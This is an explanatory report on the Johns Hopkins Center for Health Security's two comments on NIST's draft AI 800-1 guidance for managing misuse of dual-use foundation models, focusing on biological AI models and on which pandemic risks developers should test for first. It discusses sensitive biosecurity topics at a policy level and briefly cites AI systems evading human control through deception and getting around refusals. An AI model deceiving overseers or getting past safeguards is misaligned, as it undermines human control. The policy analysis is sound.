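# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comments on NIST's AI misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1)

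## The NIST guidance and the Center's two submissions

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary draft guidelines from the United States government on how developers of powerful AI models can keep other people from using those models to deliberately cause harm. The guidelines were written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies. The institute published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on July 26, 2024, and took comments until September 9, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on January 15, 2025, and took comments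 until March 15. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), a biosecurity research group, commented on both drafts.

The guidelines stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to produce guidelines to help developers, especially developers of "dual-use foundation models", with red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do what its developer wants to prevent. The definition of "dual-use foundation models" therefore determines which models AI 800-1 covers.

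Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, but NIST doesn't have to respond to comments on voluntary guidelines such as AI 800-1. When a US agency writes a binding regulation, it must answer significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency doesn't. Commenters on AI 800-1 could only offer evidence, suggest wording and put a position on the public record. NIST's notice accompanying the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credited feedback from more than 70 experts and listed the main changes, but didn't identify who had prompted each one. A change that matches one of the Center's requests is therefore only weak evidence that the Center brought it about.

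### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The institute took the order's definition over into both drafts. A model has to meet five conditions at once:

1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. The training "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that the model learns by predicting hidden pieces of the data, without people labeling each example.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
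4. It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it would.

Biden's order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities, such as training it to refuse.

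The definition excludes models mainly through its size and breadth conditions. A small model built for one narrow job falls outside it, even if that job is dangerous, and the institute acknowledged in a note to each draft that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific models. It is less clear whether a large model of proteins or genomes is "broad" enough to count, and this is the subject of the Center's longest-running disagreement with the institute.

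### One threat, seven objectives

AI 800-1 has four layers. An objective is an outcome the developer should aim for, and a practice is a suggested way of getting there. Recommendations add the details that often determine whether a practice works. Documentation is the record a developer can use to show others what it did. A developer may replace any practice with one of its own, as long as it keeps similar records and explains why the substitute works at least as well.

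As an example of how the first draft works, suppose a company is planning a new model and worries about a person with no laboratory training who wants to start an epidemic.

Under Objective 1, the company writes a threat profile before it builds the model. The profile describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do with it, and which of its abilities would matter. The company also estimates how much harm would follow and how often people might try. It considers how much the model would help compared with other software those people could already use, and whether an outside barrier would stop the attack anyway. Since the model does not exist yet, the company forecasts its abilities from those of similar models.

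Under Objective 2, the company decides how much misuse risk it would find unacceptable, weighing the model's benefits, and plans the security and safeguards it will need. Objective 3 covers model theft. Safeguards around a product do little to prevent misuse once someone has stolen the model itself, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers relying on such safeguards to halt work on the model until they could protect it from theft.

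Objective 4 covers testing. The company can start with quick automated tests on questions easier than the real task. If the model fails them, it probably cannot help with the real task. If it passes or the result is unclear, the company moves on to slower, more accurate measurements. Testers should push the model to perform as well as it can, because an attacker would. Then a red team of outside experts tries to get past the safeguards, with time and resources that resemble the attacker's or make up for the difference.

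Under Objective 5, the company releases the model only if the remaining risk falls within its own tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards after a release. Objective 6 covers watching for misuse after release, rehearsing a response, protecting employees and outside researchers who report problems, and paying bounties for flaws. Under Objective 7, the company publishes its test results and safeguards in as much detail as it safely can, and passes verified cases of misuse to AI incident databases.

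The developer makes the estimate itself at each of these steps. The institute did not set a probability of an epidemic above which a release would be unacceptable. The guidance therefore relies heavily on the developer's good faith, although the records would at least let an outsider see the developer's reasoning.

### September 2024: the Center and the other commenters

The Center has worked on biosecurity for 25 years, and its staff includes scientists, physicians, lawyers and national security specialists. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on September 9, 2024, the last day for comments, under the institution's name alone. It praised most of the draft and made four requests:

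1. Say explicitly that the guidance covers any biological AI model (BAIM), a model that works with biological data, if it also meets the order's definition.
2. Give those models a section of their own, or mark the advice that suits them especially well or badly.
3. Put high-consequence biological risks first, to help developers meet the objectives.
4. Either extend the guidance to accidental misuse, or make plain in the title and text that it deals with deliberate misuse only and write a second document about accidents.

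Other commenters asked for different changes. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, submitted its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) the same day. Its main complaint was that the science of measuring misuse risk lagged behind the practices the institute recommended. SIIA wanted the institute to supply technical guidance where it had some and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". That label would matter to companies because customers and courts can come to treat even voluntary guidelines as the normal standard of care.

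The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, thought the guidance's scope was too narrow. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI accepted the focus on malicious users but asked for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its request on accidents was close to the Center's fourth request, though the two groups approached the problem from very different backgrounds.

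A third group of comments concerned the layout. In response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed rearranging the seven objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from before training to incident analysis. NIST kept its original order, but its second draft added a diagram showing where each objective falls in the AI lifecycle. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, has claimed broader influence, stating that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

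### What the institute changed in the second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept the seven objectives and reworded every one of them.

| Objective | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
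| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

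The new draft was more than twice as long. Much of the added length came from three appendices, which cover ways of measuring misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse (Appendix D), and cyber misuse. The institute also added a section on the AI supply chain, with suggestions for eight kinds of participants besides the original developer. For example, cloud companies can help protect a model's files, and platforms that host models can adopt terms of service against misuse.

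Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do, became more prominent. In July 2024 the institute recommended comparing a model's help with the other tools available to an attacker. In January 2025 it moved the idea into the statement of scope, so the whole document applies only to the additional or novel risk a model introduces. This is sensible to a point, because blocking a new model achieves little if a would-be attacker could get the same help from one already on the market. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If each model is compared with the one before, a series of slightly more helpful models could all pass the test while the total danger grew.

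The change to Practice 2.1 probably matters most for anyone who wants to hold a developer to its commitments. In the first draft, the developer was to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, set a threshold for each threat profile and document the thresholds. In the second, the developer matches each anticipated capability to suitable mitigations and records the criteria it used. It is still supposed to consider its "risk tolerances" and record that a release fell within them, but no practice now calls for setting those limits in advance. An outsider can check a limit written down beforehand much more easily than a judgment that the mitigations were proportionate.

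Several smaller edits also softened the advice. Practice 5.3 in the first draft had developers decide whether to modify, delay or cancel a risky release, and the second draft removed "cancel". In the table of safeguards, the institute replaced the option of not developing a dangerous model with the option of delaying its development. The first draft advised developers to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, but the second made independence one of several factors to consider. The institute also dropped its advice to give information to people who were free to make a developer's failings public.

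The institute changed "model theft" to "unauthorized access" and kept almost the same definition. It also distinguished an intruder who breaks in from a legitimate user who misuses permitted access, for instance by writing prompts that get around the model's refusals. Because nobody can steal a model that its owner gives away, the new term and the "if necessary" in the heading probably reflect the wish to make the guidelines useful to developers of open models, which NIST listed among its main changes.

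The second draft dropped the glossary entry for "capability of concern", which the first draft had defined as an ability of a model that could enable malicious behavior with serious harm to public safety. The second draft's main text refers to capabilities that "may introduce misuse risk". The institute also expanded its definition of misuse risk, which now combines the probability of a harm with its size.

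### March 2025: the Center's second comment

The Center's second submission, dated March 15, 2025, has named authors: Moritz Hanke, Melissa Hopkins, Alex Zhu and Tom Inglesby, the Center's director. They welcomed Appendix D in particular and asked for more detail in it, such as links between levels of risk and specific mitigations. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, then made six new requests, all of them about that appendix:

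1. Recommend that developers study how well their safeguards reduce risk.
2. Give more prominence to accidental, unintentional harm.
3. Discourage developers more firmly from tests that closely match the making of a dangerous, transmissible agent.
4. Stress the need to test whether a general-purpose model can help someone misuse a biological one.
5. State that sensitive information withheld from the public needs suitable cybersecurity.
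6. Draw attention to the danger of someone resurrecting an extinct pathogen.

They also repeated two requests from September, in revised form:

1. Apply the guidance to foundation BAIMs, the biological models that meet the order's definition.
2. Give those models their own section or mark which advice fits them, now with references to the separate guidance on biological models that the Center expected NIST to produce.

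### What became of AI 800-1

The Center sent this submission after President Donald Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the guidelines. He revoked it on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. The institute had also cited other authority, including the National AI Initiative Act, and it left the comment period open. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also submitted a comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, dated March 14, 2025.

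In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its priorities changed. In a slide presentation of March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Work on misuse could fit under secure deployment, but it is no longer a separate focus area. The institute's old web address now leads to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the office's third name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

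As of December 2026, there is no sign of a final version of AI 800-1. NIST last updated its notice about the second draft on February 4, 2025, and in March 2026 that notice still presented the draft as the current text. The office has since published other guidance, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which it issued with NSA and CISA in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices concern AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The agencies' definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, so the document does not replace guidance on deliberate misuse.

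A newer NIST draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), may have taken the place of AI 800-1 in the series. Uplift means the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. The only evidence for the replacement is the numbering. NIST's catalog of attacks on machine learning used to be AI 100-2, and the new draft that NIST (2026) announced in November is SP 2400-102. On the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. Measuring uplift is only one part of what AI 800-1 covered.

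## Should the guidance cover AI models built for biology?

A chatbot learns mainly from text and answers in text. A biological AI model learns from data about living things, such as gene and protein sequences, and often outputs another sequence, a string of letters that stands for a molecule. A biosecurity expert can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it would help an attacker, but usually can't tell from a protein sequence alone whether the protein would do harm.

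The Center's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), which answered a separate request for information from the institute, also describes a different danger from biological models. They could produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, whereas chatbots mostly bring existing knowledge to more people. A few large companies make the leading chatbots, while academic labs and firms of every size have released hundreds of biological models, perhaps thousands. In a preliminary count, the Center found that most of these models had openly available weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. The vast majority of developers neither discussed nor applied any biosecurity safeguard.

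### The Center's two definitions

In September 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined BAIMs as "AI systems which include biological information, data, and outputs." Read literally, that could include a chatbot trained on biology textbooks. In March 2025 Hanke and colleagues used the term more precisely, to mean any AI model that can help someone analyze, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions.

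The Center adapted this wording from the definition of "chem-bio AI models" in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's October 2024 request for information, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*. The institute's version also covered chemistry and referred to "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The Center wanted "novel" removed because it is hard to tell whether a model's output is new and because safety measures shouldn't depend on someone proving that it is. Even the Center's definition doesn't cleanly separate biological models from chatbots, since a good chatbot can also help analyze a gene sequence.

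The Center preferred "BAIM" to the older term "biological design tool" because some worrying models don't design anything. Its example was a model that uses a pathogen's genome to predict how a disease will spread.

Most biological AI models (BAIMs) are too small or too specialized to be dual-use foundation models. The Center called these "narrow BAIMs" and asked the institute to cover only foundation BAIMs, the few that meet the five conditions in Biden's executive order.

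### Does ESM3 meet the order's definition?

The Center's main example was ESM3, a family of protein models that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024. The large version has 98 billion parameters, the medium one 7 billion and the small one 1.4 billion. Anyone can download the weights of ESM3-open, a modified small version. The Center went through the order's conditions one at a time.

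| Condition in the order | The Center's evidence |
|---|---|
| Broad training data | Data on 2.78 billion proteins, more than a third of the estimated 7.5 billion unique protein sequences publicly available |
| Self-supervision | ESM3 learned by predicting hidden parts of its training data |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | The largest version has 98 billion |
| Useful across a wide range of contexts | It handles proteins from all domains of biology, and its developers foresaw uses in medicine, research and clean energy |
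| High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, or easy to modify for them | The developers removed virus and toxin data before training the open version |

The Center named one other model that it thought qualified, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It is also a protein model, has 100 billion parameters, and was trained on 940 million unique protein sequences.

The evidence on self-supervision is solid. Only the largest ESM3 is big enough to qualify, because 7 billion parameters is well short of "tens of billions". Even if the institute had accepted the Center's reading in full, the guidance would not have covered the version that anyone could download and modify.

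The condition about a wide range of contexts is more open to dispute. The Center argued that a biological model can do many tasks within biology, just as a chatbot can do many tasks within language. But language tasks span many fields. A chatbot can draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a virus, while ESM3 works only on proteins. However, the order doesn't require the contexts to lie in different fields, and designing a medicine is a very different use from designing a protein for clean energy. Both readings seem reasonable, which supports the Center's request that the institute state which one it meant.

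Another part of the order lends some support to the Center's position. It required reporting for most models above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, but set the threshold at only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden's drafters evidently thought biological models deserved attention at a thousandth of the computation. However, they put this lower threshold in a different section and made no exception for biology in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

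The Center's case is weakest on serious risk. It reasoned that EvolutionaryScale's staff may have foreseen misuse because they had removed virus and toxin data, along with 9,462 related keywords. This shows that the developers were cautious, but it doesn't show that the model performs well at anything dangerous. The developers also took these precautions with ESM3-open, which is too small to meet the definition. For the large version, the Center could only point out that the developers had not mentioned removing the data.

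The Center said it was "unclear" how much ESM3 or similar models add to misuse risk, since no public studies had evaluated such risks from biological AI models. This uncertainty matters because NIST's guidance deals with marginal risk.

### What the evidence shows about biological models

By December 2024 the Center had a better argument, drawn from the ESM3 paper it had cited in September. EvolutionaryScale's researchers had compared a version of the model trained without potentially concerning viral data with a version trained on that data. They tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins, checking the predictions against existing laboratory measurements. The version trained without the data did worse on viral proteins, with no undue loss on other proteins. So a model trained on the full data learns something relevant about viruses. The test didn't measure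 whether this would help anyone cause harm, or how much it would add to what other software can do.

The comparison also suggested that developers can limit a model's abilities by choosing its training data, but the Center cited evidence against this from OpenFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers left broad categories of protein shapes out of its training data, and it still predicted them almost as well. The two experiments tested different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a developer can't assume a model will be unable to do something just because its training data lacked examples of it.

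Removing data from a model's training set may also have only a temporary effect. The developers of Evo, a model of whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. They published the weights, and within weeks outside researchers had trained the model further on viral sequences. Those researchers appear to have been doing legitimate work on a type of virus used in gene therapy. But the case is directly relevant to the order's definition, which also covers models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks.

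The size condition has since become less of an obstacle. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, and its partners released Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters and openly available weights. Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI can design working viruses as speculation. It doesn't show that the models could design a human virus, since their developers had again left such viruses out of the original training data.

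Size may be the wrong thing to look at anyway. The Center itself wrote that the most dangerous biological models might be small ones with particularly worrying abilities, and it recommended closer scrutiny for a model that met any of three criteria:

1. Its developer claims that it has a capability of concern.
2. Its developer trained it on highly sensitive biological data, such as data on what makes potential pandemic pathogens spread.
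3. Its training used more than 10^23 computing operations.

A small model could meet either of the first two. This is a more sensible way to find dangerous biological models than the order's definition, but it weakens the Center's case for relying on AI 800-1. If the institute had extended the guidance to foundation BAIMs, it might still have missed the most dangerous models, because the guidance would have covered only the largest.

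### Models that become dangerous in combination

The Center also asked for a section on foundation BAIMs, or at least for labels showing which advice applies to them. Its main reason was that the first draft focused on the misuse of one model at a time. The Center argued that a biological model's design may be of little concern by itself but become dangerous once someone feeds it into another tool. For example, a large model could produce a comparatively harmless design that a narrow model could then make more harmful. Testers who looked only at the large model would find nothing wrong. The Center therefore wanted developers to consider what their model could do in combination with other dual-use models and tools.

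The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit partnership that represents researchers in the field, raised the same worry in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), another response to the October request. EBRC warned that tools might each pass a safety test but still pose a threat when combined. It noted that scientists already chain such tools to get better results, and asked for tests that compare the risk of a combination with the risks of its parts.

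The Center acknowledged that testing each new model in combination with hundreds of existing ones could become burdensome. It proposed research into which combinations could produce the most worrying abilities, so that developers would know which ones to test. It also wanted platforms that host many tools to check who their users are, because someone who uses several models in a suggestive order might reveal an intention that no single request would.

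Some of the guidance doesn't fit biological models. In the second draft's table of safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave "biological sequence data" as an example of what developers might filter out of training. That is reasonable advice for a company building a chatbot, but a company building a protein model would have to remove most of the data the model needs to learn from. Appendix D has a narrower version that mentions viral and toxin data, but the mismatch shows why the Center wanted the advice marked.

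### How the second draft dealt with biological models

The U.S. AI Safety Institute didn't adopt either request. It didn't say whether a large protein or genome model could meet the order's definition, and it kept smaller, specialized models outside the guidance. In Appendix D, the institute focused on foundation models used as assistants, especially in laboratories. It called specialized models, such as those for protein design, "important potential sources of risk" but said evaluating them typically involves other methods, citing its October 2024 request for information.

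A note to Table D.4, which lists worrying capabilities and the tasks that could reveal them, is more explicit. It places chemical and biological AI models that could help design or test dangerous agents "out of scope for this appendix". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's October request listed foundation models trained on chemical or biological data as examples of chem-bio AI models, so the note appears to exclude even the largest ones. Oddly, if ESM3's largest version meets the order's definition, its developer should follow the seven general objectives, but the appendix on biological misuse doesn't cover the model.

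In its October request, the institute asked how to test chemical and biological models, how to reduce their misuse, and what could happen when they interact with one another or with other AI models. It opened the request less than a month after the Center's first comment, but the comment probably didn't prompt it, because a notice like this takes time to prepare.

### The Center's reply in March 2025

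Hanke and colleagues argued that the scope of the second draft didn't match its own list of threats. Appendix D repeatedly lists novel agents and new capabilities in biological design as important dangers. They thought these would most likely come from BAIMs, and that the guidance should therefore cover the BAIMs that meet the order's definition. They added that Table D.4 also attributes such capabilities to BAIMs, but this overstates what the institute wrote. The table lists design as a potential capability of foundation models in general, and the note adds only that specialized models need further consideration.

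The Center's underlying complaint is still fair. A developer who follows Appendix D will worry about new biological designs but get little advice on the models best suited to producing them. The institute could reply that a chatbot might help someone use a biological model, which would make new designs a concern for chatbot developers too.

The Center noted that many biological models are hard for non-experts to use, so how much harm they enable may depend on whether a chatbot can explain them or operate them for the user. It asked the institute to put more emphasis on testing whether chatbots can do this. This is probably the Center's most practical request about biological models, because the guidance already covers chatbots and no one has to decide what "a wide range of contexts" means. Such testing also avoids a problem with uplift studies of biological models alone. The comparison group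 in a typical chatbot uplift study has only the internet, but the Center thought it unclear what the comparison group for a biological model should have.

Hanke and colleagues said that this issue appears only very briefly, in a passage about tools in Appendix D. They didn't mention that Table D.4 already contains two tasks involving such models. Under laboratory assistance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed directing people in the use of specialized biological or chemical models, and under laboratory automation it listed using those models directly. It rated both categories "High-Impact Dual-Use", meaning that they have significant legitimate uses but serious potential for harm. The table doesn't include a way to measure the tasks. In its comment on the second draft, EBRC (2025) suggested only one possible change, which was to match the table's task categories with evaluation methods or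 point out where developers still need new ones.

Early evidence on whether chatbots could help people use biological models was mixed. The Center cited a Microsoft study in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using Rosetta, a protein design program. In December 2024, EBRC pointed to a study suggesting that chatbots did not yet help much with this. Both findings are about models that are now long out of date. Today's general-purpose models can operate other software on their own through long tasks, so the case for these tests is stronger than when the Center made it.

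### The case for separate guidance

EBRC supported Appendix D as written and thought that biological and chemical models "merit their own report". It reasoned that AI 800-1 is mainly for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, and that the models that pose the largest threat may fall outside the definition. EBRC urged the institute to work with scientists on a parallel effort.

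The technical differences favor this approach. EBRC noted that biological and chemical models have no standard form of input or output, which makes a common test hard to design. A danger threshold for protein models might not suit models of genomes or small molecules. The Center added that small academic teams often lack the money and expertise to test their own models. It suggested paying outside evaluators to test them and having experts review some projects before anyone funds them. Most of this would be hard to fit into a document written for companies with large safety teams.

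Separate guidance would also have to settle a disagreement about openness. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, it limited users to a small number of submissions a day and withheld the code. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review, and the company later released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. EBRC thought controlling access to public research data was probably not feasible and would also hinder harmless models. The Center wanted the government to discourage open publication of the weights, code or data of models with capabilities of concern, though it expected this to affect very few models.

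Hanke and colleagues welcomed the institute's work on separate guidance, but thought the largest biological models would also benefit from AI 800-1's advice on threat profiles, testing and safeguards. They wanted the institute to note where that advice does or doesn't apply to a BAIM, and to incorporate the separate guidance by reference so that readers of one document would find the other. This seems the best of the proposals, because the institute could write a test for small models without being limited by the order's definition, and developers of large models wouldn't have to guess which general advice applied to them.

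The plan depended on the second document being published. Hanke and colleagues wrote of the guidance that would result from the October request, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute had said only that responses "may inform" its approach to biosecurity. In announcing the request, NIST (2024) also spoke of developing "well-informed approaches" to the risks but didn't promise a publication. The request seems to have led to no guidance on biological models so far. If the institute had marked in January 2025 which parts of AI 800-1 suit biological models, their developers would at least have a public draft to work from.

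## Which biological harms should developers test for first?

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to list the significant ways people might misuse a model. It gave weapons of mass destruction as one of several examples, but didn't say which biological harms came first. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to tell developers to start with harms that could set off a pandemic. The Center had made a similar request in February 2024, before the draft was released. The first recommendation in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) was to prioritize guidelines and tests for high-consequence biological risks.

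### Why the Center wanted to start with pandemics

The Center based its request on *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2024), which five of its researchers wrote with two chemical engineers. The paper reviewed what 12 AI companies had made public about their biological testing by March 15, 2024. Six had published nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published both a detailed approach and a threshold, meaning a test result or ability that would trigger further action.

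The published studies also assumed different threats. A RAND team tested whether chatbots helped people plan attacks with anthrax or plague, while Gopal and colleagues looked at help with constructing a virus. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so these tests concern harms of very different sizes. Without an agreed order of priority, developers couldn't tell which result should worry them more.

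The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thought it too vague to ask whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". A plan is only part of an attack, which also takes equipment, time and hands-on skill. The question is also hard to apply to a protein model, which doesn't write plans. The Center preferred to ask whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm to the public, whatever its user intends. It wanted developers to test first for two classes of risk, in which a model does one of the following:

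1. It greatly speeds up or simplifies the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or now exist only in research laboratories.
2. It substantially helps someone create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological agents.

In both cases the virus or agent must be able to start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. The Center put these harms first because there may be little chance of stopping them once they begin. It called them a minimum and said other biological harms also needed governing.

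The two classes leave out toxins and diseases such as anthrax, which can kill many people but don't spread from person to person. They also appear to leave out dangerous viruses that still circulate in nature, unless someone alters them.

### The method behind the two classes

Pannu and colleagues started from existing work on dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also be used to cause harm. An older US policy listed seven categories of such research, and for each one they listed AI capabilities that might produce the same result. They also took the obstacles to misuse that a National Academies panel had identified in 2018 and asked which ones AI might lower. This is a reasonable way to draw up a list, but they ran no experiments, and the method doesn't show how likely any item is. They called the capabilities "generic" and said that someone still had to turn them into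 tests.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that developers should test for capabilities rather than for named pathogens or particular attack scenarios. A list of pathogens is easy to follow, but it goes out of date as biologists learn to move traits from one organism to another, and it can give a false sense of security. The Center thought such lists were still useful for controlling who can obtain the organisms.

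A revised version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2025, two months after the Center's second comment. It replaced the seven categories with 13 from the US government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (the DURC/PEPP policy). Nine belong to the policy's Category 1, which covers dual-use research in general, and four belong to Category 2, which covers pathogens with pandemic potential. Pannu and colleagues recommended testing for the Category 2 capabilities first. Three of these concern making a pathogen more dangerous to people, and the fourth includes bringing back an eradicated one, so Category 2 is close to the Center's two classes. Pannu and colleagues thought only one of the AI capabilities in the new table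 had been fully realized and scientifically validated.

### The edits to Practice 1.1

The Center proposed two edits to Practice 1.1, the first draft's advice on threat profiles. It wanted NIST to add a footnote pointing developers to the 2024 paper, and to add a ranking of each profile's capabilities to the records a developer could share, as far as the developer could disclose it safely. The Center wanted the same priorities in the five other practices that mentioned capabilities of concern.

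The ranking was the more useful of the two proposed edits because it would have let outsiders see what a company had decided to test first. The institute adopted neither edit in the second draft, where it moved threat profiles to Practice 1.2 and asked developers to record the list, how they chose it and how they would update it, but not how they ranked the items.

### How developers rank risks under Appendix D

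In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave developers a method for setting their own priorities, starting with who might attack. The institute separated states from non-state actors and described three kinds of the latter: an organized violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise or money.

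Next the developer considers what the attacker might do. The institute gave three example scenarios:

1. Someone obtains or releases a known agent that spreads and could start an epidemic or pandemic.
2. Someone obtains or releases a known chemical, or a biological agent that doesn't spread, in a crowded or heavily populated place.
3. Someone designs, obtains or releases an enhanced or new chemical or biological agent.

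The developer then asks which barriers stand in the attacker's way and whether the model would lower them.

| Barrier | What stops the attacker | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Lack of scientific knowledge and hands-on skill | It could give detailed guidance |
| Operational | Lack of facilities, money, time or staff, and suppliers' checks on customers | It could help with planning, but can't supply a laboratory |
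| Motivational | Never having thought of it, expecting it to be too hard, fear of being identified | It could make the task look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices |

Finally, the developer compares scenarios on three factors: how much harm a successful attack would do (severity), how much risk the model adds (counterfactual effect), and how likely models are to become able to overcome the barrier within the period the developer is assessing (likelihood).

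The invented numbers below show how the factors interact. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt, and the developer multiplies severity by the increase in the chance of success and by the likelihood that the model gains the ability.

| Harm and attacker | Severity | Chance of success without and with the model | Likelihood that the model gains the ability | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe known harm, skilled team | 100 | 20% and 21% | 90% | 0.9 |
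| Less severe new harm, trained individual | 40 | 1% and 11% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Severe known harm, novice | 100 | 0% and 3% | 90% | 2.7 |

The skilled team is by far the greatest danger, since it has a 20% chance of success with no model at all. But the model barely changes that chance, so the team ranks last, below a new harm less than half as severe. For a novice, the same severe harm ranks first because the novice could do nothing without help.

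The order also depends on guesses. If the likelihood for the new harm were 20% instead of 50%, its added risk would fall to 0.8 and it would rank last. The institute supplied no formula or weights, so two careful developers could rank the same harms differently. It asked developers to document how they weighed the factors and suggested consulting government agencies, which know more about real attackers.

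### The three use profiles

Table D.4 sorts seven categories of task by how much legitimate use they have. "Mixed Dual-Use" tasks have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. The only category the institute put here is bringing scientific knowledge together. "High-Impact Dual-Use" tasks, which could do serious harm, fall into four categories: laboratory assistance, laboratory automation, acquiring or making agents, and designing them. "Predominantly Harmful" tasks, which have almost no legitimate use, fall into two: turning agents into weapons and getting around biosecurity controls.

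The profiles are meant to help developers choose safeguards. A company might ask users for basic identification before a mixed task and for proof of institutional affiliation before a high-impact one. It might restrict predominantly harmful tasks much more tightly.

This grouping makes sense for deciding who gets access but would be a poor guide to what to test first. Designing a new pandemic agent falls in the middle group, because the same skills help scientists develop medicines and vaccines. Help with dispersing a chemical that can't spread beyond the people it reaches falls in the strictest group. A developer who read the table as a list of priorities would put the smaller harm first. The institute suggested mapping each capability to the stage of an attack where it would matter, which it thought might be more useful.

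### How closely the second draft matches the Center's request

The institute moved somewhat closer to the Center's position. It opened its advice on identifying risks by singling out new agents and agents that spread, and it said that severity may matter most for agents that could cause "cascading effects beyond initial release". Like the Center, it counted harm to animals, plants and the environment. It also pointed developers to the DURC/PEPP policy as a framework to build on.

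However, it gave the Center's two classes no fixed priority. Appendix D covers chemical weapons and agents that don't spread, and a developer who follows the method could reasonably put one of those first. For AI-specific considerations, the appendix's notes cite a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues on AI and biological misuse, but the notes don't cite Pannu and colleagues. The overlap may simply be because the institute and the Center both drew on established thinking about dual-use research.

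### The request to name extinct pathogens

In March 2025 Hanke and colleagues approved of the three scenarios but asked that the one about known agents that spread also mention resurrecting extinct pathogens, such as smallpox or extinct strains of influenza. People would have no natural immunity to these, and treatments and vaccines might not be readily available.

The Center also argued that this danger doesn't depend on advanced biological models. Information about these pathogens already exists, so a chatbot could make it easier to use. This concern fits the guidance well, since chatbots are the models it most clearly covers.

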